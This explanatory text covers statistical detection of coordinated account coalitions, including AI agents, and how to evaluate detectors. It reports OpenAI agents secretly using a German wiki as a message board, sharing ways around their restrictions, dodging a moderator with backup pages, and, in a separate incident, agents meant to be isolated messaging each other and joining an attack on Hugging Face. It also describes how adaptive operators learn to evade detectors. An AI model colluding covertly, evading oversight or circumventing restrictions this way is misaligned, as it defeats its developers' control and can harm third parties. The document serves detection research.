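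A better null model accounts for the matches by shuffling each account's match-time activity only among the match windows, and its other activity only among the other windows. The expected overlap between two fans is then 8.7, so an overlap of 12 is no longer very surprising. Similarly, shuffling posts only between the same hour on different days allows for sleep and working hours. In the real operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied, allowing for daily habits removed most of the average signal.

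However, a coalition that posts only during matches will also look normal under this null model. If the investigator shuffles within narrower periods, the test flags fewer innocent users but misses more coalitions. With one window per period, shuffling changes nothing, so no result can be significant. The right period length depends on what ordinary users were reacting to, so the investigator can't determine it from statistics alone.

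Fandoms cause a different problem, because fans often coordinate on purpose. Followers of a pop group may agree on a hashtag and an hour, then post as often as they can to make it trend. Protest organisers hand out template messages and a list of politicians to send them to. These people will not look independent even after the test allows for news and daily habits, because they are acting together. Rejecting the null model shows only that accounts are connected in some way, as were the gun-control supporters in Pacheco and colleagues' study.

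Comparing a suspicious group with sincere groups is more informative than comparing it with independent individuals. A platform could measure synchrony in 99 fan clubs and campaign groups that it has good reason to consider genuine. If the suspicious group is more synchronised than all of them, its p-value is 1 in 100. This is much larger than 1 in 530,000, but it addresses what the platform needs to know, which is whether the group is more synchronised than sincere groups are. The comparison groups have to resemble the suspicious group because error rates can differ widely between communities, as *TeleTwin* found on Telegram.

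AI agents can also look coordinated without any contact with each other. If a company gives a thousand copies of one model the same task, they may visit the same pages and use the same phrases only because they share a model and a task.

### The agents on the German wiki

A 2026 case produced enough public data to try these methods on agents outside a simulation. On 4 September, four researchers from the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, into a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Thousands of agents, which called themselves OpenAI models, left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, according to *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), a single-author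 preprint from October that re-analyses the researchers' data. Press reports give between 15,000 and 18,000 posts. The number of agents is less certain than the number of names, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

The agents were working on timed web research tasks, not running an influence campaign. They used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool their results, and share ways around the restrictions placed on them.

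*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) traces the agents' activity from 24 May, when they began posting lists of links. A volunteer moderator was the first to notice, on 2 June, and started cleaning up. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. By 19 June the agents had noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity dropped to zero on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business) reports that the researchers found the pages only in late August, while looking for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

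Several traces pointed to OpenAI:

- In their posts, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI models, and many ended with a sign-off line giving the agent's name.
- Around half of the account names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.
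- The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports.

Each trace is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can claim to be an OpenAI model and Azure has many customers. Together they made a good circumstantial case, and OpenAI then confirmed the central point in a statement on 5 September, saying that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency*, 2026). It called this misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developers did not intend. In the statement, OpenAI gave no numbers and did not say when it had found out. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six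 reports on other or related episodes from the previous six months.

The AI safety group Redwood Research reported that in a separate incident in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

The wiki posts are better evidence of leaderless coordination outside a simulation than the reports on AI-run influence campaigns, because the messages survive. They show agents asking peers for help, passing on answers and adapting when a human intervened. Some of the messages that Murtuza quotes set rules about what to post, so a few agents may have organised others, but nothing in these accounts shows one agent in charge. As with fox8, the discovery depended on carelessness. The agents tried to keep their pages up and avoid the moderator,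 but they signed their posts, and their usernames contained their developer's name. A hostile coalition would be unlikely to identify itself this way.

Researchers then searched other sites for the same traces. One gave the data to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and recurring phrases (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*). Volunteers soon listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity. Some finds are convincing, such as the more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa that agents exchanged on simple text-sharing sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). But most consist of only a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. Searching the whole web for a set of phrases involves an enormous number of comparisons, so a few matches on an obscure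 page are weak evidence unless the phrases are very distinctive.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for the same kind of activity and found unapproved edits that it attributes to OpenAI agents. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas meant for practice. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Agents with similar tasks may well end up on the same sandbox pages, and a test that assumes independence could easily misclassify this as coordination.

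### A circular test of the wiki data

Murtuza wanted to measure how much the agents on the German wiki had coordinated. The public dataset contains 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages) by 3,103 agent identities. Murtuza paired revisions made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and counted the pairs that came from two different agents. Murtuza then shuffled the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times to see how many such pairs chance would produce.

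In the first version of the test, all 2,286,667 pairs of revisions were cross-agent, with a p-value of about 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give. This result was worthless as evidence of coordination, although it looked overwhelming and fitted what the Nightingale researchers had described. Murtuza had reused code that drew a network of connections between agents, and this code had already removed every pair in which both revisions came from the same agent. The real data therefore had to score 100%, while each shuffle put the same name on both revisions of some pairs and so scored less. Any dataset with many repeat editors would have produced the same p-value.

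Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of cross-agent pairs equalled the total. If the code had let through even a few same-agent pairs, the error would have been much harder to notice.

The corrected test formed the pairs regardless of who had made the revisions. The share of cross-agent pairs then depended heavily on which pages and agents the test included.

| Version of the analysis | Pairs | Cross-agent pairs |
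|---|---|---|
| Circular test | 2,286,667 | 100% |
| Corrected, busy pages included, agents with at least 5 edits | 556,513 | 95.17% |
| Busy pages excluded, all agents | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| Busy pages excluded, at least 3 edits | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| Busy pages excluded, at least 5 edits (main result) | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| Busy pages excluded, at least 10 edits | 9,306 | 78.70% |

Eight busy pages, out of 2,655, account for about 95% of the pairs in the second row. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, so a page with 10 revisions has 45 possible pairs, while the wiki's welcome page, with 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, has 2.7 million. Almost every visitor passes through such a page, so its edits show that many agents came to the wiki but not that any two of them worked together. Murtuza first dropped the busy pages from the whole study. This was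 also a mistake, because agents repeatedly vandalised the front page and the moderator restored it at least nine times, which made it one of the most important pages in the incident. The final version excludes busy pages only from the analyses they would distort.

### Why the corrected result does not rule out coordination

In the main result, 88.55% of pairs were cross-agent, which is below chance. The subset included 606 agents, and if all of them had been equally active, random shuffling would give about 99.8%. The shuffle test gave a p-value of about 0.001, the smallest that a two-sided test of this size can return. Agents followed their own edits more often than expected by chance, and the deviation had the same direction at all four activity thresholds.

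Murtuza attributes this to single agents building up long pages of links by saving them repeatedly. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the statistic can't distinguish such sessions from conversation. Suppose one agent asks a question on an otherwise empty page, another answers, the first replies and the second confirms. These four revisions form six pairs, four of them cross-agent. The exchange scores 67%, far below 99.8%, so an obvious conversation counts as evidence against coordination.

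The test also had little power, meaning it was unlikely to detect coordination even if plenty existed. Chance alone would make about 99.8% of pairs cross-agent, so coordination could raise that share by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the 27,162 pairs, only about 45 would be same-agent by chance, but the real data contained 3,110, so ordinary repeat editing would hide any increase in cross-agent pairs. Murtuza acknowledges this limitation and cautions against over-reading the result in either direction.

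A shuffle that kept editing sessions intact would be a fairer comparison. The current one scatters each agent's name across unrelated revisions, which breaks up the sessions and guarantees that real agents look unusually attached to their own pages. Murtuza suggests a stricter method, the quadratic assignment procedure, which shuffles whole agents instead of single revisions. This would require a different statistic, because swapping whole agents doesn't change the number of same-agent pairs. An investigator could test, for instance, whether agents that mention each other by name also edit the same pages more often than other agents do.

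The content of the posts is more informative. A first search for generic words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" found communication in only 33 of 13,692 revisions. Murtuza became suspicious when the count stayed at 33 after 3,175 revisions were added to the data, including those of the front page, where much of the conversation took place. The raw posts showed that the agents had their own vocabulary and wrote about relays, cohorts, timers and numbered rounds. A search using a word list based on this vocabulary found communication in 4,320 revisions, or 31.6%.

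This is strong evidence that the agents were talking to each other, but the precise figure is less certain. Murtuza checked 132 of the flagged revisions and found that every one contained at least one of the more reliable terms, so the weakest terms, such as an @ sign inside a web address, did not inflate the count. The check does not show how many flagged revisions were really messages, or how many messages the list missed because they used other words. The list also came from the same data it was used to measure, so it may work badly on the next group of agents.

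An aggregate statistic can therefore suggest that agents are not coordinating even when the data is full of messages between them. The pair test measured who edited a page after whom, but the agents coordinated through what they told each other. On a platform where members talk privately, a defender would have only the data on edits.

### When a tiny p-value answers the wrong question

Murtuza also tested whether deleting pages reduced activity, by comparing the number of edits to the page in the seven days before and after each of 3,969 deletions. Edits fell by 0.6 per page on average (p ≈ 10<sup>−107</sup>). Murtuza takes this as a sign that deletion suppressed activity more often than it provoked a return.

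The decline is certainly not due to chance, but this only rules out the null model, in which activity is equal before and after a deletion. There are several reasons to expect a decline even if deletions had no effect. A moderator can delete a page only after somebody has written it, so every deleted page has some earlier activity. The agents were also finishing timed tasks and had no reason to keep editing a page once they had its answers. Most importantly, activity across the wiki stopped on 22 June. For any deletion during the surge of the previous week, the seven days afterwards include days when almost no agents were active anywhere.

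A better comparison would match each deleted page with a similar page of the same age that the moderator had not yet reached. It would also have to follow the agents to their backup pages, because a deletion may move a conversation without ending it. Some agents clearly persisted, since the data link 62 revisions by 53 agent identities to specific deletions that those revisions undid.

### A procedure for coordination tests

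Murtuza ends with an eight-point checklist. The procedure below puts its points in working order and adds safeguards against the other errors described above.

1. **List every field in every file.** Murtuza first tried to guess which revisions restored deleted pages, and only later found that the dataset already labelled them.
2. **Check by eye that the files fit together.** One file on the wiki incident added a prefix to page names and another did not, so the software matched none of 5,217 deletions. After a correction it matched 3,969. A date-reading function also silently dropped 3 of 903 valid timestamps in a test file. An unexplained zero is more likely to be a bug than a finding.
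3. **Measure every signal before removing any accounts.** Investigators often drop accounts with only one or two actions, but some coalition members appear once, restore a page and vanish.
4. **Let one action count toward several signals.** When Murtuza gave each revision a single label, the broadest label absorbed so many that four rarer behaviours came out at exactly zero.
5. **Read a sample, including actions that no signal flagged.** The flagged ones show how often a signal is wrong, and the others show what it misses.
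6. **Look for pages, posts or events that attract everyone.** Exclude them from pair counts, but keep them in analyses that they don't distort.
7. **Write down the null model in words.** It should state which habits and events the shuffle preserves, and how a sincere group would score.
8. **Form the pairs without using the accounts' identities.** Identities should enter only when the test counts the pairs, in the same way for the real data and every shuffle.
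9. **Run the whole analysis on scrambled identities.** At a 5% threshold, it should find coordination in about 5% of scrambled datasets. The circular test would have found it nearly every time, which would have exposed the error at once.
10. **Report the size and direction of the deviation with the p-value.** Include the number of comparisons and shuffles too. "Significant at 0.001" would have described the corrected wiki result accurately, and most readers would have taken it to mean the opposite of what the test found.

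## Evaluating a detector against opponents that adapt

A test against chance can show that some accounts are unusually alike, but not what share of coalitions a detector catches or how long it will keep catching them. To measure both, an evaluator needs accounts whose coalition membership is already known, and a coalition that has a chance to respond to the detector.

### Four sources of labels

Most studies take their labels from platform takedowns. Researchers still use the archives Twitter published of accounts it had removed as parts of state-backed operations. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), for instance, uses 26 datasets that contain both operation accounts and ordinary ones for comparison. Takedown labels cover only what a platform noticed, so accounts from an operation that Twitter missed may be labelled ordinary, and a detector that correctly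 flags them would be scored as producing false positives. The 2026 paper also excludes accounts with fewer than ten tweets, which removes any operation accounts that were too short-lived to post that many.

Labels are more reliable when operators admit that an account is automated or reveal it by mistake. The Observatory on Social Media found the fox8 accounts with simple search rules and then checked them by hand. Its paper also mentions an older set of 23 Twitter accounts that openly described themselves as bots. But good results on such accounts show only that a detector works against operators who were careless or had nothing to hide. The fox8 dataset also contains only text, so researchers can't use it to test a method that relies on relationships between accounts. A firm like IntelEye, which admitted to running agent accounts, could supply much better data by publishing its records.

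Researchers can also write a campaign themselves and insert it into real data, as *TeleTwin* did with Telegram channels. They then know every member of the campaign, and the surrounding activity is real. But the real users wrote their posts before the campaign existed, so they can't answer it, believe it or pass it on.

Full simulation, such as the campaign in the study by Orlando and colleagues, solves this problem because simulated users can react. However, it leaves out the variety of real people, which matters a great deal.

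Labelling accounts by eye is unreliable. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li et al., 2024) cites a 2017 crowdsourcing test in which people correctly labelled fewer than 24% of sophisticated spam bots. Those bots did not have modern language models.

### A simulation in which every detector failed

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested their detectors inside a simulated Telegram. Qwen2.5-72B played 100 channels, each with the style and posting habits of a real one. The simulator also replayed real messages from 20 other channels, mostly those of official bodies and state media, to supply news. For each simulated channel, the model read recent messages and chose what to post or forward.

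The result was lifelike by some measures. Nobody told the agents that a war between Israel and Iran had begun in June 2025, but over three months their daily number of posts about the region had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number.

The researchers added ten campaign channels and ran the simulation for a week, twice in each of three conditions. The semantic detector had found a similar reworded campaign perfectly in real data, but here its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, barely better than chance. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

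One cause was that ordinary posts diluted the campaign. Alongside the same four campaign posts, the campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day, compared with ten in the real-data test. By *TeleTwin*'s formula, the campaign then adds only about 0.4 to a channel's suspicion score. In the real data, 0.4 would still have been well above the median of 0.14 and close to the top tenth of ordinary channels, so dilution alone would have made the campaign harder to find but not invisible.

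The larger cause was the simulation's high background score. Before anyone added a campaign, the median ordinary channel scored 6.1, about 40 times the real figure. The agents all used the same model to react to the same headlines, so they kept writing nearly the same thing. A campaign that adds 0.4 to a score of 6 does not stand out from ordinary activity.

In two of the conditions, each campaign channel also appeared in the feeds of five ordinary channels, and some of these picked up its claims. In each of the two runs with the reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels restated the fictional story in their own posts. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none restated the story. The detector flagged 11 of the 15 in each run. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that the channels a campaign persuades are among the easiest to mistake for its members.

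The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The detector flagged more than half of all ordinary channels, so it would have flagged about eight of any 15. In the runs with a vaguer story, it flagged six to nine of the ten or twelve channels that had restated the story, when chance alone would give five to seven. The worry is still reasonable, because a person who believes a false story and repeats it posts content similar to the campaign's. To tell the two apart, a defender would need to know who told the story first and how each account behaved before the story appeared.

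### When ordinary users write with AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis see their simulation as a warning about real platforms, where ordinary users increasingly write with AI. A rough calculation shows how this could develop. Suppose a share *a* of all posts comes from a single model, and two posts resemble each other as much as those in the simulation only if both come from it. The median channel's score is then about

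0.14 × (1 − *a*²) + 6.1 × *a*²

When 10% of posts are AI-written, the score rises from 0.14 to 0.20, a change a defender might not notice. At 30% the score is about 0.7, and at 50% it is 1.6, which is higher than the 1.4 a channel would get from a campaign of four posts a day.

This overstates the danger, because people use different models, give them different instructions and have different things to say. But similarity is measured between pairs of posts, so it grows with the square of the AI-written share. A similarity threshold that has worked for years could therefore fail fairly quickly. A platform can guard against this by checking every few weeks how alike its ordinary accounts are and resetting the threshold, although a higher threshold will also miss more campaigns. Evidence that doesn't depend on wording, such as an account's history or whom it supports, would become more important.

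### A benchmark that was too easy in one respect

Qiao and colleagues built a test set from the recorded histories of 1,907 real Reddit users and 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. The bots' task was to spread disinformation in six news forums while joining in ordinary discussion. The team then tested 11 existing detectors, none of which checks for coordination as such.

A method that read only the text scored 50.8% accuracy, worse than the 66% it would have scored by flagging nobody. The best method based on account statistics, such as posting frequency, reached 77.5%. Graph neural networks, which also use the pattern of replies, did best, with a top score of 89.9%.

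According to the paper's summary, existing detectors do worse on AI-driven bots. This is true of methods based on text or account statistics, but the best graph method scored slightly higher here than its 86.8% on TwiBot-20, an older set of Twitter accounts.

That success is partly an artefact. The real users' comments were recorded beforehand, so no human in the data replies to a bot, and a graph method can learn to recognise bots by the lack of human replies. Qiao and colleagues noticed this and reversed some of the links so that humans appeared to reply to bots. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered when they reversed so many links that the reversals became a pattern the method could learn too. They expect people to reply more often as bots become more convincing, and fox8 had already gained real followers.

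The two test environments had opposite flaws, since the campaign was too hard to spot in the simulated Telegram and the bots were too easy to spot in the Reddit data. *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng, Carley and colleagues, 2026) compared generated bot networks with data on real bots and people and found that both the networks and the language differed. A detection score from a simulation therefore means little unless somebody has checked that the simulated users resemble real ones in whatever the detector measures.

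### Detection as a game

Even perfect labels describe only what a coalition did before it encountered the detector. Deploying the detector changes the behaviour it was built to recognise. Ren and colleagues saw a small example of this when recall fell after rounds of bans.

Computer scientists have studied the contest between detectors and adaptive opponents as a game for two decades. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues considered a spammer who alters messages until a filter lets them through, though each alteration has some drawback for the spammer. The filter's designer works out which alterations would still be worthwhile and builds a filter to catch messages altered in those ways. This approach assumes that the spammer and the designer know a lot about each other.

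Hardt and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2016) has the designer move first and publish the rule. A person with behaviour *x* then switches to whichever behaviour *y* gives the largest value of

f(*y*) − c(*x*, *y*)

where f(*y*) is what the person gains from the rule's verdict on *y*, and c(*x*, *y*) is the cost of switching. The designer wants a rule whose verdicts, after everyone has switched, match what people were really like before.

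Suppose a marketplace knows that accounts which would naturally write more than 20 reviews a day are fraudulent. Escaping a flag is worth $5 a day to any account, and each review it gives up costs it $1. If the marketplace publishes a limit of 20, fraudsters who would have written 21 to 25 reviews cut back to 20 and pass. If it publishes a limit of 15, every fraudster would have to give up at least six reviews to pass, which costs more than $5, so they carry on and get flagged. Honest accounts that would have written 16 to 20 cut back to 15 and pass.

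The stricter limit gives the right verdict every time, but it makes honest reviewers write less, and those who haven't heard of it get flagged. The defender also has to know the costs. If escaping a flag is really worth $10 to a fraudster, the limit of 15 lets through everyone who would otherwise have written up to 25 reviews.

A coalition has an option that a single account doesn't, because it can move work from one account to another.

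### Four hundred posts a day

Suppose a coalition wants to publish 400 campaign posts a day, 100 for each of four messages. It can use 100 accounts that each post all four messages, or 400 accounts that each post one message, chosen at random every day. Every account also writes ten ordinary posts a day. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | 100 accounts | 400 accounts |
|---|---|---|
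| Campaign posts per account per day | 4 | 1 |
| Campaign share of an account's posts | 29% | 9% |
| Accounts to obtain and maintain | 100 | 400 |
| Ordinary posts to write per day | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Pairs of accounts | 4,950 | 79,800 |
| Matching campaign posts per pair per day | 4 | about 0.25 |
| Output lost if the platform bans 20 accounts | 20% | 5% |

With 400 accounts instead of 100, each account is much less visible, and the tie between any two is 16 times weaker. The larger group is easier to find than this suggests, because each member has weak ties to more accounts. For a common family of search methods, detection depends roughly on how the number of members times the evidence per pair compares with the square root of the number of accounts searched. That product is 100 × 4 = 400 for the smaller group and 400 × 0.25 = 100 for the larger one, so it falls by a factor of 4.

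Splitting the work therefore weakens the group's signal by a factor of four. If chance matches are about equally common in both cases, the defender can make up for this by searching a population one sixteenth the size. Watching for sixteen times as long would also work, but only if the group kept the same accounts throughout.

This requires the coalition to run four times as many accounts and produce four times as much ordinary writing. AI has made the writing cheap, so the accounts are probably the larger expense. Each new account also leaves registration and device records, which a platform can use but the calculation leaves out. Testing a detector against one fixed number of accounts misses this trade-off. A better evaluation would keep the campaign's total output constant and report recall for several ways of dividing it among accounts.

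### Training against opponents that learn

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, by Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, is the most thorough test of adaptation so far. Both the detector and a simulated operator learn during the study, which uses 20 information operations from Twitter's archives, 12 for training and eight held back. The operator starts with the habits of the archived accounts and then decides how and when to post, while a language model writes the text.

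The detector reads an account's posts one at a time and, after each, flags the account, clears it or waits for more. The penalty for clearing an operation's account is twice the penalty for flagging an ordinary one, and each wait carries a small penalty. Tian and Rizoiu ran ten versions of this game with operators that had different starting habits and goals, then trained a final detector on the resulting operators, from easiest to hardest.

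The table gives macro-F1 scores on test sets that are half operation accounts and half ordinary ones, where guessing scores about 0.5. The last column shows scores for operators that practised against a separate detector before the game began.

| Detector | New accounts, same operations | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later period | Practised evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text only) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
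| Coordination network | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| IOHunter (network and text) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Same design as the final detector, archives only | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Final detector | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

All five detectors score equally well on new accounts from familiar operations, which is how evaluators often test them. Their scores differ widely on an unseen actor (a state whose operations were not in the training data), although nobody in the archives was adapting to these detectors. The text-only detector scored 0.26 against practised evaders, which is far worse than guessing, so it must have rated many of them less suspicious than ordinary users.

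The score of 0.78 in the last column overstates the final detector's performance, because the detector had trained against those same operators. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a new operator to evade each finished detector. The final detector missed 18–23% of these new operators, the lowest miss rate of any detector they tested. This is good evidence that training against varied opponents helps, at least within the limited time the new operators had to learn.

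On real accounts from unseen actors, the final detector scores only 0.02 higher than IOHunter, and both scores vary by about 0.03 between training runs. IOHunter uses connections between accounts and was never trained against an adaptive opponent. Evidence about groups and training against adaptation may each solve part of the problem. If so, a detector with both should do better still, but the study did not test one.

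Each simulated operator was also a single account that learned to look ordinary on its own and had no reason to hide connections with the others. The experiment therefore can't show how well a coordination detector would work against a coalition that hides its connections.

The study gives some evidence on whether hiding makes a campaign less effective. Operators rewarded only for engagement took up the rapid, emotional reposting that had exposed earlier campaigns, and a fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. But when Tian and Rizoiu took operators that had already learned to evade detection and rewarded them for both engagement and evasion, those operators gained about 11 predicted reactions per post. Evasion had improved their survival by 32 percentage points, and they lost only 3 of those points. A model predicted the engagement, so the exact figures are uncertain.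 Still, a defender shouldn't assume that an evasive campaign must be ineffective.

### An evaluation protocol

An evaluator should check the background activity before adding a campaign. If the test data include simulated users, the evaluator should compare their posts with real ones for topics, similarity and the size of reposting cascades. This comparison would have revealed *TeleTwin*'s problem.

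The next step is to divide the data by tactic. If accounts from one operation appear in both the training and the test data, the detector can score well by memorising that operation's patterns. The detector that Tian and Rizoiu trained only on archives lost much of its accuracy on unseen actors for this reason. Holding out a whole tactic is stricter than holding out an operation. For example, an evaluator might train on campaigns that share links and test on campaigns that never do. The test campaigns should also come from a later period. When Tian and Rizoiu trained that detector on data from 2018–2019 and tested it on data from 2021, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.74 when the training data ran through 2020.

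Tian and Rizoiu measured how differently two groups of accounts behave, which requires no labels. Detectors transferred less well between groups whose behaviour differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.58 over 18 pairs. The measure can help evaluators choose which groups to test first, but similar behaviour doesn't show that a detector will work on a new group. Accounts run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, were the closest to the Internet Research Agency's, yet the detector trained only on archives still missed 58% of them.

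Evaluators then need to recalculate precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, at the real base rate. Against adaptive operators, Tian and Rizoiu's final detector caught 85% of operation accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. Its precision is 89% on a balanced test set, but 0.8% if one account in 1,000 belongs to an operation.

The average delay before a detector flags an account can mislead, because it leaves out the accounts the detector missed. The detector trained only on archives took 4.8 steps on average to flag an adaptive operator and the final one took 5.1, but the first missed 43% of the accounts, compared with 15% for the final one. Counting a missed account as active until the end of the campaign would give a fairer figure. The share of the campaign's views that came before the flag would be better still, since a detector that reacts after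 most people have seen the posts has prevented little.

Recall after each round of bans needs two columns, as this made-up example of a coalition with 100 accounts shows.

| Round | Members still active | Caught | Recall this round | Total caught so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 72% |
| 3 | 28 | 4 | 14% | 76% |

The last column keeps rising even as the detector catches a smaller share of the remaining accounts. Recall can fall even if no account adapts, because the first round catches the most careless members and leaves those that were already harder to find. This may explain part of the decline in Ren and colleagues' experiments. To separate this effect from adaptation, the evaluator can run a second copy of the campaign in which the survivors learn nothing about the bans. Any additional fall in recall in the first copy is due to adaptation.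 A third copy, in which the coalition replaces its lost accounts, would be closer to what a platform faces.

An average can also hide members that a detector never catches. Schneider and colleagues found that their classifier consistently misjudged a small set of accounts, and suggest that operators may keep some accounts for cover and use others for the actual work.

Finally, *TeleTwin*'s uneven errors are a reason to report false positives separately for each community. Each percentage should appear with the number of accounts, because one mistake in a group of eight channels moves the error rate by 12.5 points.

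No published study of an agent coalition appears to have met all of these conditions. The hardest is testing against a realistic coalition that adapts as a group, because this requires a simulation, and existing simulations have unrealistic backgrounds.

### How much to disclose

Outsiders can't check a platform's claims about its detector without access to the detector, its data or both, and coalitions can read whatever the auditors publish.

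The theory of strategic classification suggests that the risk depends on how hard it is to adapt to a rule. If a platform announces that it flags accounts for posting identical sentences, a coalition can easily reword them with a language model, and the rule becomes useless. A rule that gives weight to years of varied contact with unrelated people would keep more of its value after publication because such a history is hard to fake, but it would also count against every honest newcomer.

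Keeping a detector secret gives it only limited protection. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, the operators never saw the detector's rule or its scores, only whether the account was still running. Operators trained only to evade detection still improved their survival by 17 to 32 percentage points against a standard detector they had not faced in the game. A real coalition gets the same kind of information whenever it loses an account. But it has to pay for each attempt, which the simulated operators did not, so secrecy is more useful on a platform where accounts are expensive.

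A platform can fairly safely publish its detector's error rates, the assumed base rate and the breakdown by community. A coalition can learn little from them about how to behave, and they are the facts outsiders most need to judge whether the detector is fair. Publishing the exact thresholds and the list of signals is riskier, but the platform could show them to auditors in confidence.

Researchers face the same choice. Antonakaki and Ioannidis released their campaign labels, detector code and evaluation scripts, but withheld the campaign texts and the prompts behind them. They offer the campaign generator to other researchers on request. Qiao and colleagues published their simulation code, as did Orlando and colleagues. Open code lets others find mistakes like the missing replies in *BotSim*, although the *BotSim* team found that one itself. Schneider and colleagues suggest releasing summaries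 of real users' data, with enough random noise added to protect individuals.

Public test data also become less useful over time, because designers tune detectors to them and coalitions can use them to practise evading detection. An independent evaluator could keep a set of campaigns secret, run each platform's detector on them, publish only the scores and replace the campaigns regularly. These tests would have to use copies of platform data, because planting a fake campaign on a live site would deceive real people.

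The conflict between explaining a decision and hiding how the detector works is sharpest when a platform flags a single account. An innocent user needs to know the reason to contest the flag, but a coalition of agents would learn from the same explanation which trace exposed it.

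## What a platform can do when the evidence is uncertain

Even a good detector gives a platform only a probability, such as a 60% chance that an account belongs to a coalition. Suspending the account may silence someone who did nothing wrong, but doing nothing may let the coalition go on deceiving people. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### A rule for acting

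Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a coalition, C<sub>fp</sub> the cost of acting against an ordinary account (a false positive) and C<sub>fn</sub> the cost of leaving a member alone (a false negative). Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>fp</sub>. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C<sub>fn</sub>. Acting is the better choice when

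*p* × C<sub>fn</sub> > (1 − *p*) × C<sub>fp</sub>

which rearranges to

*p* > C<sub>fp</sub> / (C<sub>fp</sub> + C<sub>fn</sub>)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a standard reference for such decisions, shows that the threshold for acting against an account depends only on the ratio between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of missing a member. If a wrongful suspension does 20 times as much harm as a missed member, the platform should suspend an account only when *p*, the probability that it belongs to the group, exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, as they might be for a temporary cut in how many people see an account's posts, the threshold is 50%.

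Probabilities are easy to confuse with odds when setting a threshold. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong flag and 5 to a miss, and gives the threshold as 1/5. That is the threshold in odds, which corresponds to a probability of 1/6.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 accounts rated at 95% turn out to be members. A detector's score of 0.95 may not be calibrated in this way. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a coalition. The evidence then has to be about 1,000 times as likely for a member as for an ordinary account to raise the probability to 50%, and about 20,000 times as likely to raise it to 95%. A flag from Tian and Rizoiu's final detector is only 8.5 times as likely for an adaptive operator as for an ordinary account, which at this base rate justifies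 only a closer look. These ratios multiply when signals are independent, so two independent signals that are each about 140 times as likely for a member would together be enough for a suspension. Signals with a common cause, such as links and phrases from the same news story, add much less.

Strong evidence against a group can be too weak to justify suspending each account in it. A platform may be 97% sure that a cluster of accounts is a coalition, but clusters also include bystanders. If one in ten accounts in such a cluster is a bystander, each account has about an 87% chance of belonging to the coalition, which is too low for suspension. There is also a 3% chance that the whole cluster is innocent, so a person should examine a large cluster before the platform suspends it.

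A platform has to judge how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A wrongly suspended marketplace seller may lose her income, while somebody who opened an account yesterday loses very little. The harm from missing a member of a coalition is only the harm that acting would have prevented. If the coalition can replace a suspended account within the hour, suspension prevents very little, so the platform needs stronger evidence to justify it.

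### From watching to suspension

The table applies the rule to six responses. The costs are invented, on a scale where a missed member costs 1.

| Response | Cost if used wrongly | Threshold | What the coalition learns | What an ordinary user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | 0.005 | 0.5% | Nothing, until the platform acts | Limits on what the platform collects and how long it keeps it |
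| Rate limit | 0.25 | 20% | How much activity triggers the limit | A notice, and a limit that expires by itself |
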